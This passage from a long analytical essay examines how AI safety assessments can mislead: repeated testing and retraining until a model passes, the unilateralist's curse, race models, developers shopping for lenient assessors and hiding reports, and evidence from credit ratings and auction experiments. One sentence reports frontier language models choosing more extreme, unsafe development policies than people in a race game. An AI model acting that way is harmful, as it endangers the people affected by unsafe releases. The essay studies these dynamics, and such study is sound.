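A developer with only one assessor can get the same effect as having five by repeating the test five times. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each time, independent of earlier results, its chance of passing at least once is 41% after five attempts, 65% after ten and 90% after 22.

Repeated assessments make a clearance by chance more likely only if each attempt brings new errors. An assessor's lasting bias stays the same between attempts, so repeating the same test on the same model may add little to the probability. Changing the test questions, the assessor or the model adds more.

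Retraining is harder to judge than retesting because it may remove the danger. Suppose each attempt starts from the same flawed model and has a 20% chance of fixing it. With the error rates above, 16% of attempts yield a safe model that passes and 8% yield an unsafe one that passes. A model that passes therefore has a one-in-three chance of being unsafe, however many attempts came before it.

But the developer seldom knows how well retraining works. If half of all flaws respond to it in this way and the other half never do, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 53% chance of being unsafe, and one that passes only on the tenth has a 77% chance. The number of failed attempts is therefore evidence about whether the model that passed is safe, and someone who sees only the final result lacks that evidence.

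Buyers can do something similar across different systems by satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The disappointment that tends to follow is called the *satisficer's curse*, which is also the title of a 2013 working paper. Suppose a hospital assesses one system after another and buys the first with an estimated risk below 0.5%. As in an earlier example, true risks centre on 1%, and both the true risks and the errors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The system it buys will typically have an estimated risk of 0.17% and a true risk of 0.41%, and 42% of the systems that pass will have a true risk above 0.5%.

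With a stricter limit, the hospital buys safer systems, but their risk estimates are less trustworthy. If the limit is 0.1%, the system it buys typically has an estimated risk of 0.05% and a true risk of 0.22%, more than double the limit. The size of this error depends on the limit and not on how many systems the hospital rejects first, whereas the optimizer's curse grows with the number of options compared.

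### Several developers with similar models

When any one of several companies can release a similar model, the effect is the same as a rule that one clearance suffices. This situation is called the unilateralist's curse. In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the curse, each of N agents estimates an initiative's value to the world with an independent error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each agent wrongly goes ahead with probability p, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1−p)ᴺ, the same expression as for five assessors.

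If an initiative's true value is one standard deviation of the estimation error below zero, a single agent goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 50% with four agents and 58% with five. Companies, unlike these agents, also profit from a release. If each company counts that profit as offsetting half the harm, the chance with five companies rises from 58% to 84%.

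Some of the paper's historical examples are clearer than others. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, as many others could have done, and their descendants became the country's most hated pest. In the late 1970s staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments knew and had kept secret. According to the paper, it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake, and the problem is worse when nobody can undo the step. It should therefore be worse for a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, than for one that offers a service it can switch off.

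Their remedy is the *principle of conformity*. An agent in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough that if all did the same, the group would on average act neither too often nor too rarely. They describe three ways to comply:

- The agents can pool their data and reasoning, though this may be slow, and impossible if the information is itself the hazard. They may still disagree afterwards.
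- Each can correct its own estimate by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. If true values and errors have the same spread, two agents should act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and four only when it exceeds 1.
- Each can keep its opinion but defer in what it does, to existing law, to a majority vote or to its best guess of how such a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias.

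In a simulation with five agents, a majority vote did nearly as well as deciding with perfect knowledge. Deference has also worked in practice. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until participants at the Asilomar conference settled on guidelines in February 1975.

The result of a vote on release depends on who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act only because they thought the initiative was a bad idea and so never developed those means. If only frontier developers voted on a release, the vote would similarly exclude anyone who had judged such models too dangerous to build.

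### Objections to the principle of conformity

Critics have attacked the principle on historical grounds. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, lists people who did great good by defying the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that social pressure, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so another reason to conform would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues had raised the same objection, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his peers presumably would not have. They answer that successes may be easier to remember. They add that the curse might have done good on balance in the past by offsetting excessive deference, and still do harm where that deference has faded. This seems right, but the principle then needs a separate argument for each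 field. For AI releases, one would have to show that developers feel less pressure to hold back than to go ahead.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the theory but doubts that it matters often. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on even if most rivals would not, because many later stages exist to catch dangers. International negotiation makes it unlikely that one city will start cooling the planet alone. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and cites future AI as an example of all three. A frontier AI release in 2026 fits his description fairly well, since disclosure laws and voluntary testing leave the decision with the developer.

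A more technical objection is that the curse arises only when agents are naive. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another forum post, applies a 1998 analysis of juries by Feddersen and Pesendorfer. Several scientists must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each has a private impression that is correct with probability p. If everyone followed their own impression, a scientist's choice would matter only when all the others had formed bad impressions and stayed silent. In that case, with five scientists and p = 75%, even a scientist with a good impression should stay silent, because the chance that the paper is beneficial would be 1 in 28.

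But if everyone stays silent whatever their impressions, silence carries no information, and each scientist should trust their own impression after all. The stable solution is for each scientist with a good impression to publish only some of the time, with a probability of about 15% in a group of fifteen. A harmful paper is then published 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. That is still worse than the 25% error rate of one scientist deciding alone. If the fifteen shared their impressions and took a majority vote, they would err in less than 2% of cases.

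Experiments suggest that most people aren't this cautious. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, and games for money with members of the public. Participants shared a goal but had different information. They often imposed an event on everyone when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They did this less when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they were reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad outcome. Those conditions might fit a handful of frontier developers better than a large crowd, but participants still typically imposed the event too readily.

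In one of the games, only one of two boxes holds a reward, and the group opens box A unless any member insists on box B. Baldava's 2025 simulation, *Unilateralist*, approximated the players' behaviour. In that approximation, players in groups of three insisted on B when they were about 76% sure, close to the ideal of 75%. In groups of 40, the ideal rises to about 96%, but players' thresholds rose by only about one point. If all 40 used that threshold, they would open B about 90% of the time when the reward was in A, compared with 5% at the ideal threshold.

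### Rivals who want to be first

The developers considered so far went ahead because they misjudged the risk. A developer that judges the risk correctly may still go ahead to avoid losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

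If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With n teams and enmity e between them, winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. It loses ε/n from the extra risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity reduce safety, and a higher μ increases it.

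The paper's formulas also cover teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has less reason to take risks. But knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the danger. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all know everyone's. The model gives no reason for assessors to keep findings about risk from one another, because the information it varies is about capability and every team already knows exactly how dangerous its choice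 is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who each decide whether to deploy an advanced AI first. In the basic version, both suffer the same loss D if it goes wrong. The loss cancels when a player compares leading with following, so a larger catastrophe does not deter deployment. Tan then lets the players disagree about risk, with each believing that its own system would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with a lower probability π₂. Going first then has an extra benefit of D(π₁ − π₂), which Tan calls the saviour premium.

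For example, suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs 5, and the winner takes everything. A player who gives itself a 90% chance of safety and its rival 80% will deploy once the prize is worth 0.56. If it gave both 90%, it would wait until the prize was worth 1.11. The prize alone would justify the risk only at 1.67. A player that fears catastrophe more will therefore deploy for a smaller prize. Tan presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but in the original curse nobody has a rival, and chance errors are enough to cause a release. Here the cause is each player's fixed belief that it is the safer one, which at least one of them must have wrong.

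The result also depends heavily on the assumption that somebody will deploy anyway. If restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely, the size of the catastrophe matters again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses this reasoning to reach the more hopeful conclusion that self-interest can lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence once the expected harm from a catastrophe passes a threshold. Its calculations use a 15% risk of catastrophe. But if states make their own estimates and these fall on both sides of the threshold, the most optimistic state has a reason to race, so the unilateralist's curse applies again.

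Laboratory evidence on races is recent. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose unsafe development no less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker, since the link with race position was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The analyses of opponents' moves and race position were exploratory, done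 after the planned tests had found nothing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same game, extended it to more than two companies, and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

These participants knew the maximum risk. Participants in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues had to judge an uncertain outcome, but they had no rival to beat. AI developers face both uncertainty and rivalry, and neither experiment measures how much more readily rivalry would lead them to act on their own optimistic estimates.

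## When developers choose who assesses them

In the examples so far, the developer had no say in who assessed its model. In practice, it may choose the assessors, pay them, grant or refuse them access, and decide which of their reports to publish. This allows *assessor shopping*, which means seeking several assessments, or choosing the assessor, so as to use the most favourable result.

Shopping for assessors can lower the published risk because the developer hides the higher reports or because the teams lower their estimates in the hope of more work. In the three-team example, readers who see only the lowest report see 7% on average instead of the true 10%. They would also see 7% on average if the developer published every report but each team had taken three points off its honest figure. Requiring developers to publish every report would bring the average back to 10% in the first case but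 change nothing in the second, because the teams would share the same bias.

### Adverse selection among systems and among assessors

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Owners of used cars know how good their cars are, but buyers can't tell, so all the cars sell at one price. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody will pay 1. At a price of 0.75, the average quality drops to 0.375, and buyers would pay only 0.56. At any price, the cars offered are worth less than that price to buyers on average, so none are sold.

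*Adverse selection*, a term from insurance, is this tendency for worse risks to come forward when the people deciding whether to take part know more about the risk than those who deal with them. Akerlof notes that as the price of medical insurance rises, the people who still buy it are increasingly those who are sure they will need it.

The developers of the riskiest systems have the most to gain from a lenient assessor. Suppose a strict assessor clears 80% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, as in earlier examples, while a lenient one clears 90% and 40%. Switching to the lenient assessor raises a safe model's chance of clearance by 10 points and an unsafe model's by 30. If the lenient assessor charges more or has a slightly worse reputation, only developers that suspect their model is unsafe may find the switch worthwhile. If nine in ten models are safe and every developer uses the strict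 assessor, 1.4% of cleared models are unsafe. If only the developers of unsafe models switch to the lenient assessor, and buyers see only that a model has a clearance, the figure rises to 5.3%, which is higher than the 4.7% that would result if every developer used the lenient assessor.

Developers can sort themselves like this only if they know more than outsiders about how risky their systems are. That seems likely for dangers that show up in internal use, but less likely for dangers nobody has found yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a related problem: without credible audits, less cautious developers can spend less on safety than responsible ones and still make similar claims.

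Adverse selection affects the assessors too. If developers pay only the assessor whose report they use, the one lenient assessor among five in an earlier example earns 49% of the fees instead of 20%. The lenient assessor can then expand while the others struggle, even if all five are honest and none of them knows which one is lenient. An assessor that raises its standards may also lose work. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) cites a press report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage ratings fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

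### What models of credit ratings predict

Economists have worked out the consequences most fully for credit ratings, in which an agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating and can often decide whether investors see it.

In a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp, rating agencies report honestly, but issuers choose which ratings to publish. Agencies give nearly identical ratings to simple assets, so an issuer publishes them all, because more information makes investors less uncertain and willing to pay more. Ratings of complex assets differ more, and past a certain level of complexity the issuer does better to publish only the highest one. Published ratings are then too high because of the winner's curse, and here the issuer has an incentive to cause it. The curse grows with disagreement, so developers gain the most from shopping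 for a favorable assessment when their systems are hardest to assess. The result also depends on investors overlooking the selection, as Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) note in *The Credit Ratings Game*.

In Bolton and colleagues' own model, rating agencies can lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency gets a private signal about which it is. The signal is right with a known probability, say 80%. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay to have it published, and never pays for a bad one. An agency with a bad signal can therefore earn its fee only by calling the investment good. If the investment fails, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. If bad investments fail half the time, investors catch a lying agency 40% of the time (80% × 50%), so the agency lies if the fee is more than 40% of what its reputation is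 worth.

The fee depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. Suppose an issuer without a rating can sell one unit to every investor at 1.1, while a trusting investor who sees a good rating will buy two units at 1 each. The other investors know that a rating from an agency that calls everything good is worthless, and don't buy. If a share α of investors are trusting, such an agency can charge up to the issuer's extra revenue, which is 2α − 1.1 per investor. If the expected loss of reputation from lying is 0.5, the agency tells the truth until more than 80% of investors are trusting. Lying would earn it only 0.3 with 70% trusting, but 0.7 with 90%.

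The threat of discovery is probably weaker for AI. If an unsafe system causes visible harm in 2% of cases instead of half, an assessor that covers up the danger has a 1.6% chance of being caught. It would have to value its reputation at more than 60 times the fee for that risk alone to keep it honest. The model leaves out assessors who care about safety for its own sake, as many in this field presumably do. But it also predicts that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings for issuers that bring them a lot of business. There are few frontier developers, so a specialist assessor that lost one would lose much of its work.

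Adding a second rating agency can make the market work less well. Even if both agencies are truthful, the issuer of a bad investment gets at least one good rating 36% of the time, compared with 20% when there is only one agency, and it can hide any bad rating. Bolton and colleagues find that the market works less well with two agencies than with one over a broad range of assumptions, although two honest ratings contain more information than one. In a two-period version of their model, where the value of a reputation comes from future business, the market always works less well with two.

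They also considered making issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating. This removes the agency's reason to lie, but the issuer can still buy several ratings and show only the best. To stop that, the issuer would have to disclose every rating it had obtained. Even then, an AI developer that knew the assessors' methods could guess which assessors would be lenient and never approach the rest.

### Why silence should count as bad news

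According to an older argument, hiding reports shouldn't work at all. Grossman (1981, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a buyer should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the box has no label, the buyer should conclude it is empty.

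The same reasoning applies to risk reports. Suppose buyers know that a developer holds one outside report, which is equally likely to put the risk at 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%.

1. If developers never published, buyers would assume the average, 9%. A developer with a report of 1% or 5% would do better to publish it.
2. Once those developers publish, silence means 10% or 20%, an average of 15%. A developer with a report of 10% now does better to publish too.
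3. Only developers with a report of 20% are left, so silence means 20%, and they gain nothing from it.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. It also happens when there are several reports. If buyers know that three assessors have reported but see only two reports, they will assume the worst about the third, so the developer might as well publish it. Buyers can then use all three, and the bias from selection disappears. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a salesman with several pieces of data will disclose them all if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell if he has withheld any.

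Unravelling stops if buyers can't tell a hidden report from one that never existed. A developer with a favourable second report will still publish it. But if a developer publishes no second report, buyers can't assume it is hiding an unfavourable one, so a developer that is hiding one can pass for one that stopped at the first. A developer that did stop has no easy way to prove it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that unravelling also fails when sellers learn the quality of their own product from a test that usually, but not always, reveals it.

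### One published report out of an unknown number

Sangiorgi and Spatt model this uncertainty with two honest agencies. An issuer buys one rating and, if it is good, decides whether to buy another. If investors can see which ratings were bought, the issuer publishes every rating it buys and needs only one. If they can't, the issuer may buy a second rating and hide it if it is bad.

Suppose an AI model's risk is either 2% or 10%, with equal odds. Each assessor reports one of these figures and is right 80% of the time. A buyer who sees a report of 2%, and knows it is the only one, should put the risk at 3.6% (80% × 2% + 20% × 10%). If a second assessor reports 10%, the two reports cancel out and the estimate goes back to 6%. If both report 2%, the estimate falls to 2.5%.

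If 100 developers have a favourable first report and half of them seek a second, on average 34 will get another favourable one and publish both, while 16 will get an unfavourable one and hide it. Buyers will then see 66 developers with a single favourable report, made up of the 50 who stopped after one and the 16, or 24%, who are hiding a bad one. Buyers who know these proportions should put the risk at 3.6% + 24% × (6% − 3.6%), or 4.2%. Sangiorgi and Spatt's pricing formula has the same form, with a discount for the chance that the issuer has hidden a bad rating subtracted from the value of the published rating at face value.

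| Developers that seek a second report | Chance that a single favourable report comes with a hidden unfavourable one | Risk that buyers should infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 24% | 4.2% |
| 75% | 49% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 74% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 6.0% |

A buyer who takes the report at face value puts the risk at 3.6% in every row. Unravelling works again in the bottom row, because every developer has two reports and buyers know it, so hiding one is pointless. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that this would happen in their model if ratings were free. Hiding works only because ratings cost enough that some issuers stop at one, so buyers can't tell whether an issuer that shows one rating is hiding another.

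Being able to hide a report also gives developers more reason to seek one. When half the developers seek a second report, buyers estimate the risk at 4.2% for a developer that stops at one favourable report. If it seeks another, there is a 68% chance that the estimate falls to 2.5% and a 32% chance that it stays at 4.2%, for an average of 3.0%. If buyers could see every report, their estimate would start at 3.6% and still average 3.6% after the second, so the developer would have no such reason to pay for it.

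The buyers in this example are not too optimistic on average, but they still make mistakes. If they accept risks of up to 5%, they accept every system with a single favourable report, including the 24% for which the full evidence implies a risk of 6%. If their limit is 4%, they reject all of these systems, including the 76% for which the full evidence implies a risk of 3.6%. Sangiorgi and Spatt find the same kind of waste in their model, where issuers sell bad projects at a profit after hiding a rating. They also find that secrecy leaves issuers worse off overall. A developer with nothing to hide would therefore benefit from a credible way to show how many assessments it had commissioned.

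### Which of these conditions hold for AI

A developer's money is only one source of pressure on an assessor. A commercial firm may fear losing a client, but a nonprofit that takes no fee may fear losing access to the next model. Nobody can test a model before release without the developer's permission, unless a government can compel the developer to give access, so the developer can choose its assessors even if somebody else pays them. Fixing the fee in advance would not remove an assessor's fear of losing access.

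Once an AI model is released, anyone who can use it can test it and publish the results. Credit rating agencies do something similar when they issue unsolicited ratings, which the issuer did not request. In a model by Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013), unsolicited ratings are lower than solicited ones but not biased downwards, because issuers request all the favourable ratings. An agency that publishes unfavourable ratings shows investors that it resists inflating them, and under certain conditions this leads to stricter standards overall. Uninvited testers of AI models might have a similar effect, but usually too late to influence the release. They may also lack the deeper access that an invited assessor gets.

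Whether unravelling can work depends on the assessor's right to publish. METR is to publish its own risk assessments of Anthropic's models, so if it published nothing about a new model, outsiders would notice and could reasonably ask why. METR's reports therefore come close to meeting Grossman's conditions, but the developer's internal tests don't, because outsiders don't know how many there are.

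Grossman's argument also applies only to claims that a buyer can easily check. Grossman writes that a doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but not that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Similarly, a developer can prove that an outside team tested its model for three weeks, but a claim that the model is very unlikely to cause serious harm is much harder to check. Publishing every report would therefore still leave readers unsure how far to believe them.

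A developer with a safe model might seek out the strictest assessor to stand out from its rivals, but this would counter adverse selection only if failures become public. Bolton and colleagues cite Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2010) on sellers who approach a demanding certifier first because a failure there can stay secret. So when a buyer sees a clearance from a lenient assessor, a stricter one may already have refused to clear the model.

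Some buyers do make such allowances. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) finds that investors demand higher yields on corporate bonds whose ratings are biased upwards. It is less clear that buyers of AI systems would do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* claims that companies and government agencies could rely on credible audits instead of evaluating frontier systems themselves. That would save a lot of duplicated work, but it would also make these buyers more like the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model, and so raise the value of a favourable report from a lenient assessor. *Improving the safety of AI evals*, an older forum post, warned that people might deploy a certified system with fewer safeguards than an uncertified one.

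Bond investors also have a stronger reason than AI buyers to be sceptical, since they lose their own money if a rating is wrong. When an AI system helps someone carry out a cyberattack, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, so a buyer may suspect that the developer shopped around for a favourable assessment and still see no reason to pay less. Regulators could apply the discount on the public's behalf, but they would need to know how many assessments the developer had sought and have some power over the release.

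## What bidders do in auctions and procurement

Economists have mainly used auctions to study whether people allow for selection without being told to, because a bidder who doesn't allow for it loses money. The arithmetic is the same as in AI risk assessment, although a bidder overestimates the value of a prize, while a developer would underestimate a risk. When firms compete for a contract and the lowest cost estimate wins, the error is an underestimate, as it would be for the developer.

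### How much a rational bidder should discount

Most laboratory auctions use a simple kind of error. The prize has the same value for everyone, and each bidder receives a private estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of that value, above or below. The n estimates divide this range, which is 2ε wide, into n+1 gaps of equal average width. The highest estimate lies one gap below the top, so on average it exceeds the true value by

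ε − 2ε/(n+1) = ε(n−1)/(n+1)

For normal errors the corresponding figure is σ·m(n), as before. If ε is $12, the highest estimate is too high by an average of $4 with two bidders, $7.20 with four and $9 with seven. A bidder who wins only when holding the highest estimate must subtract this amount to break even, so the discount must grow with the number of rivals.

Making a profit takes a further discount. Wilson (1977) first worked out the best bid in such auctions when all bidders reason alike. For errors of this kind, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, show that bidders should adjust their estimates by about ε, almost regardless of the number of rivals. Extra rivals make the winning estimate less reliable, which favors a more cautious bid, but they also leave less room for profit, which favors a more competitive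 one. In this design the two effects nearly cancel. With ε at $12, the winner should make about $4.80 against three rivals and $3 against six. Someone who corrects a risk estimate has no profit margin to set, so only the break-even adjustment applies, and that always grows with the number of assessors.

Milgrom and Weber (1982) extended the theory to a much wider class of auctions, and one of their results can be used to test whether bidders are rational. Rational bidders assume that their own estimate is the highest and discount it heavily, so unbiased public information about the prize reassures most of them and raises the average price. If the winner has been overestimating the prize, the same information should lower the price.

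### Jars of coins and a takeover bid

In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) had 419 business students bid for jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8, but the students didn't know this. Their average estimate was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. Selecting the highest bid more than offset the students' tendency to guess too low. Similarly, a panel of AI assessors who overstate a risk on average could still include one who understates it.

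The students knew the size of their group (4 to 26), but their average bid hardly changed with it. As a result, the winning bid rose by about 18 cents for each extra bidder. Students also made little allowance for their own uncertainty, bidding only three cents less for each extra dollar in the width of their 90% confidence interval. A few wildly high bids strongly affected the results, and in 22 of the 48 auctions the average winning bid was below $8. The experiment therefore shows that the curse is easy to produce, but not that it always occurs.

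A second task, which Thaler describes, has no rival bidders and works like Akerlof's used-car market. A company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, who know the value, and 50% more to a buyer, who doesn't. The average company is worth $75 a share to the buyer, but an offer of $60 loses money on average, because owners accept it only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, and those companies are worth an average of $45 to the buyer. Every positive offer has an expected loss for the same reason, so the buyer should offer nothing.

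Over 90% of participants made a positive offer, and a majority offered between $50 and $75. Practice barely helped. When 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and saw the result each time, five learned to offer a dollar or less, and the others' offers drifted up towards the end. Since the owners follow a known rule, these players can't have misjudged anyone else's strategy. They apparently failed to consider beforehand what an accepted offer would imply about the company.

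### Practice and professional experience

A single classroom exercise is weak evidence of how people who bid for a living behave, so Kagel, Levin and their colleagues ran long series of auctions in which players started with some cash, saw every bid and the true value after each round, and dropped out if they went bankrupt. According to Kagel's survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, winners in beginners' first nine auctions lost $2.57 on average, where rational bidders would have made $1.90, and about 40% of players eventually went bankrupt.

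Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, tested students who had already taken part in at least one common value auction experiment. In groups of three or four, they made 58% of the predicted profit. In groups of six or seven, the same students responded to the extra rivals by bidding more aggressively and so lost money, because they had learned how to bid in a small group but not why it worked.

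The table compares them with students who had even more practice and with the participants in Dyer and colleagues' experiment, who competed to supply an item of unknown cost.

| Participants | Bidders per auction | Predicted average profit | Actual average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with some practice | 3–4 | $7.48 | $4.32 |
| Students with some practice | 6–7 | $4.82 | −$0.54 |
| Students with the most practice | 4 | $6.77 | $3.37 |
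| Students with the most practice | 7 | $3.86 | $0.76 |
| Students new to supply auctions | 4 | $5.02 | −$0.37 |
| Construction executives | 4 | $5.42 | −$1.01 |

The predictions differ partly because the size of the errors differed, so the two profit columns are best compared within a row. Even the most practised students made only about half the predicted profit in groups of four and a fifth in groups of seven. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, attribute the later profits both to experience and to the worst bidders going bankrupt and dropping out.

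Although the executives had worked in construction for more than 20 years on average, in an industry where contracts routinely go to low bidders, they did no better than students. When the number of bidders rose from four to seven, they raised their prices slightly, but not by enough. With ε at $12, their average loss grew from $0.57 to $1.98. Only five executives took part, in a single session, so the experiment is weak evidence about the profession, but it does show that long experience doesn't guarantee a correct adjustment.

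Dyer and colleagues asked why construction executives who lost money in the laboratory could stay in business outside it. One reason is that firms' real costs differ, so a low bid is not always a mistake. Firms can also recover some losses by renegotiating. But Dyer and colleagues think the main reason is that executives rely on rules of thumb that work in their own market and fail outside it. They therefore expect the winner's curse to be strongest in new markets and in those where participants come and go.

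The test with public information gave similar results. When Kagel and Levin announced the lowest estimate, prices in small groups rose by 38% of the predicted amount. In large groups they fell by $1.79, where theory predicted a rise of $1.78. The executives' winning offers rose by $2.91 after an announcement that should have lowered them by $1.60. Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999) challenged the 1986 experiment in a comment on *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*. Kagel concedes in his survey that the experiment's predictions for public information were miscalculated, but reports that the correct ones are even higher, which makes the fall in large groups harder to reconcile with rational bidding.

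Beginners also overbid when they know that somebody else is better informed. In another experiment the survey describes, one bidder in each auction knew the exact value, and the others knew that such an insider was present. With ε at $6, beginners who won lost an average of $1.68 in groups of four and $3.68 in groups of seven. Experienced players who won made small profits.

Open auctions helped more. As the price rose, players could see when each rival dropped out and infer roughly what that rival had estimated. In groups of seven with ε at $12, beginners lost $1.80 on average, compared with $3.75 under sealed bids. Players simply averaged their own estimate with those they inferred from the rivals who had dropped out. Averaging lowers the highest estimate even if no one understands the winner's curse.

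### Were the losses a gamble with someone else's money?

Hansen and Lott (1991) offered an explanation in which the players were rational. Nobody could lose more than the cash in their account, so a player with little left could keep any gain from a reckless bid and escape most of the loss.

Kagel and Levin replied that 48 of their 50 bidders always had enough cash to make overbidding unprofitable. The argument also implies that people will bid more recklessly in small groups, where a high bid is more likely to win, but the students bid more recklessly in large ones. Lind and Plott (1991) repeated the experiments but let players earn steady money in a second market, which almost eliminated bankruptcy, and largely confirmed the results. These replies seem sufficient for the laboratory, but the argument may still apply outside it, since a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes has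 a reason to accept an optimistic estimate even if it knows the estimate is too low.

Lind and Plott noted a puzzle in how players bid. Players lost money, but their bids were closer to the rational ones than to those of someone who ignored selection entirely. Eyster and Rabin (2000) explain this with a model in which people only partly allow for selection. If decision-makers treat risk assessments the same way, some optimism bias would remain after they made their own allowances, but less than the formulas for uncorrected estimates imply.

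### Oil leases

The evidence from oil leases, where engineers first described the curse, is harder to interpret. Companies bought 164 tracts in Alaska's 1969 North Slope sale, according to the Alaska Division of Oil and Gas' *Summary of All Lease Sale Results*. Thaler reports that the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%. But bidders who all discounted correctly would also have produced gaps this large if their estimates differed widely enough.

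Returns are better evidence. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983), whose results Thaler reports, studied 1,223 leases sold in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969. At a discount rate of 12.5%, companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value. Sixty-two percent of the leases were dry and only 22% made a profit. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) studied the same sales with a real discount rate of 5% and different assumptions about prices, and found that the companies would have made money overall even if oil prices had stayed flat. So whether the industry as a whole lost money depends largely on what return one thinks it should have earned.

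Hendricks and colleagues also calculated how much each of 18 companies or consortia would have made if it had scaled all its bids up or down while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve would have made more with lower bids. The median bidder would have made the most by bidding 68% of what it did, and Texaco by bidding 15%. But the calculation uses hindsight in a business where a few large finds determine profits. If each firm were equally likely to turn out to have bid too high or too low, independently of the others, at least 12 of 18 would turn out to have bid too high about 12% of the time, so the count is less persuasive than the size of the median error.

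They also found that companies lost money on average on tracts with seven or more bidders, as the students did in large groups. Their preferred explanation doesn't involve irrational bidding. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so a company could have lowered its bid by the right amount for the number of rivals it expected and still overpaid when more turned up.

Economists who doubt that experienced firms fall for the winner's curse can also cite evidence from oil auctions. Cox and Isaac (1984) had argued from theory that rational bidders would not suffer from it. Hendricks and Porter (1988) tested a related prediction on tracts next to ones that companies had already drilled. Those companies knew much more about the neighbouring tracts than outsiders did, so an outsider who ignored this would tend to win the poor tracts and lose money. The outsiders roughly broke even while the companies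 that had drilled nearby made large profits, which suggests that the outsiders allowed for their disadvantage.

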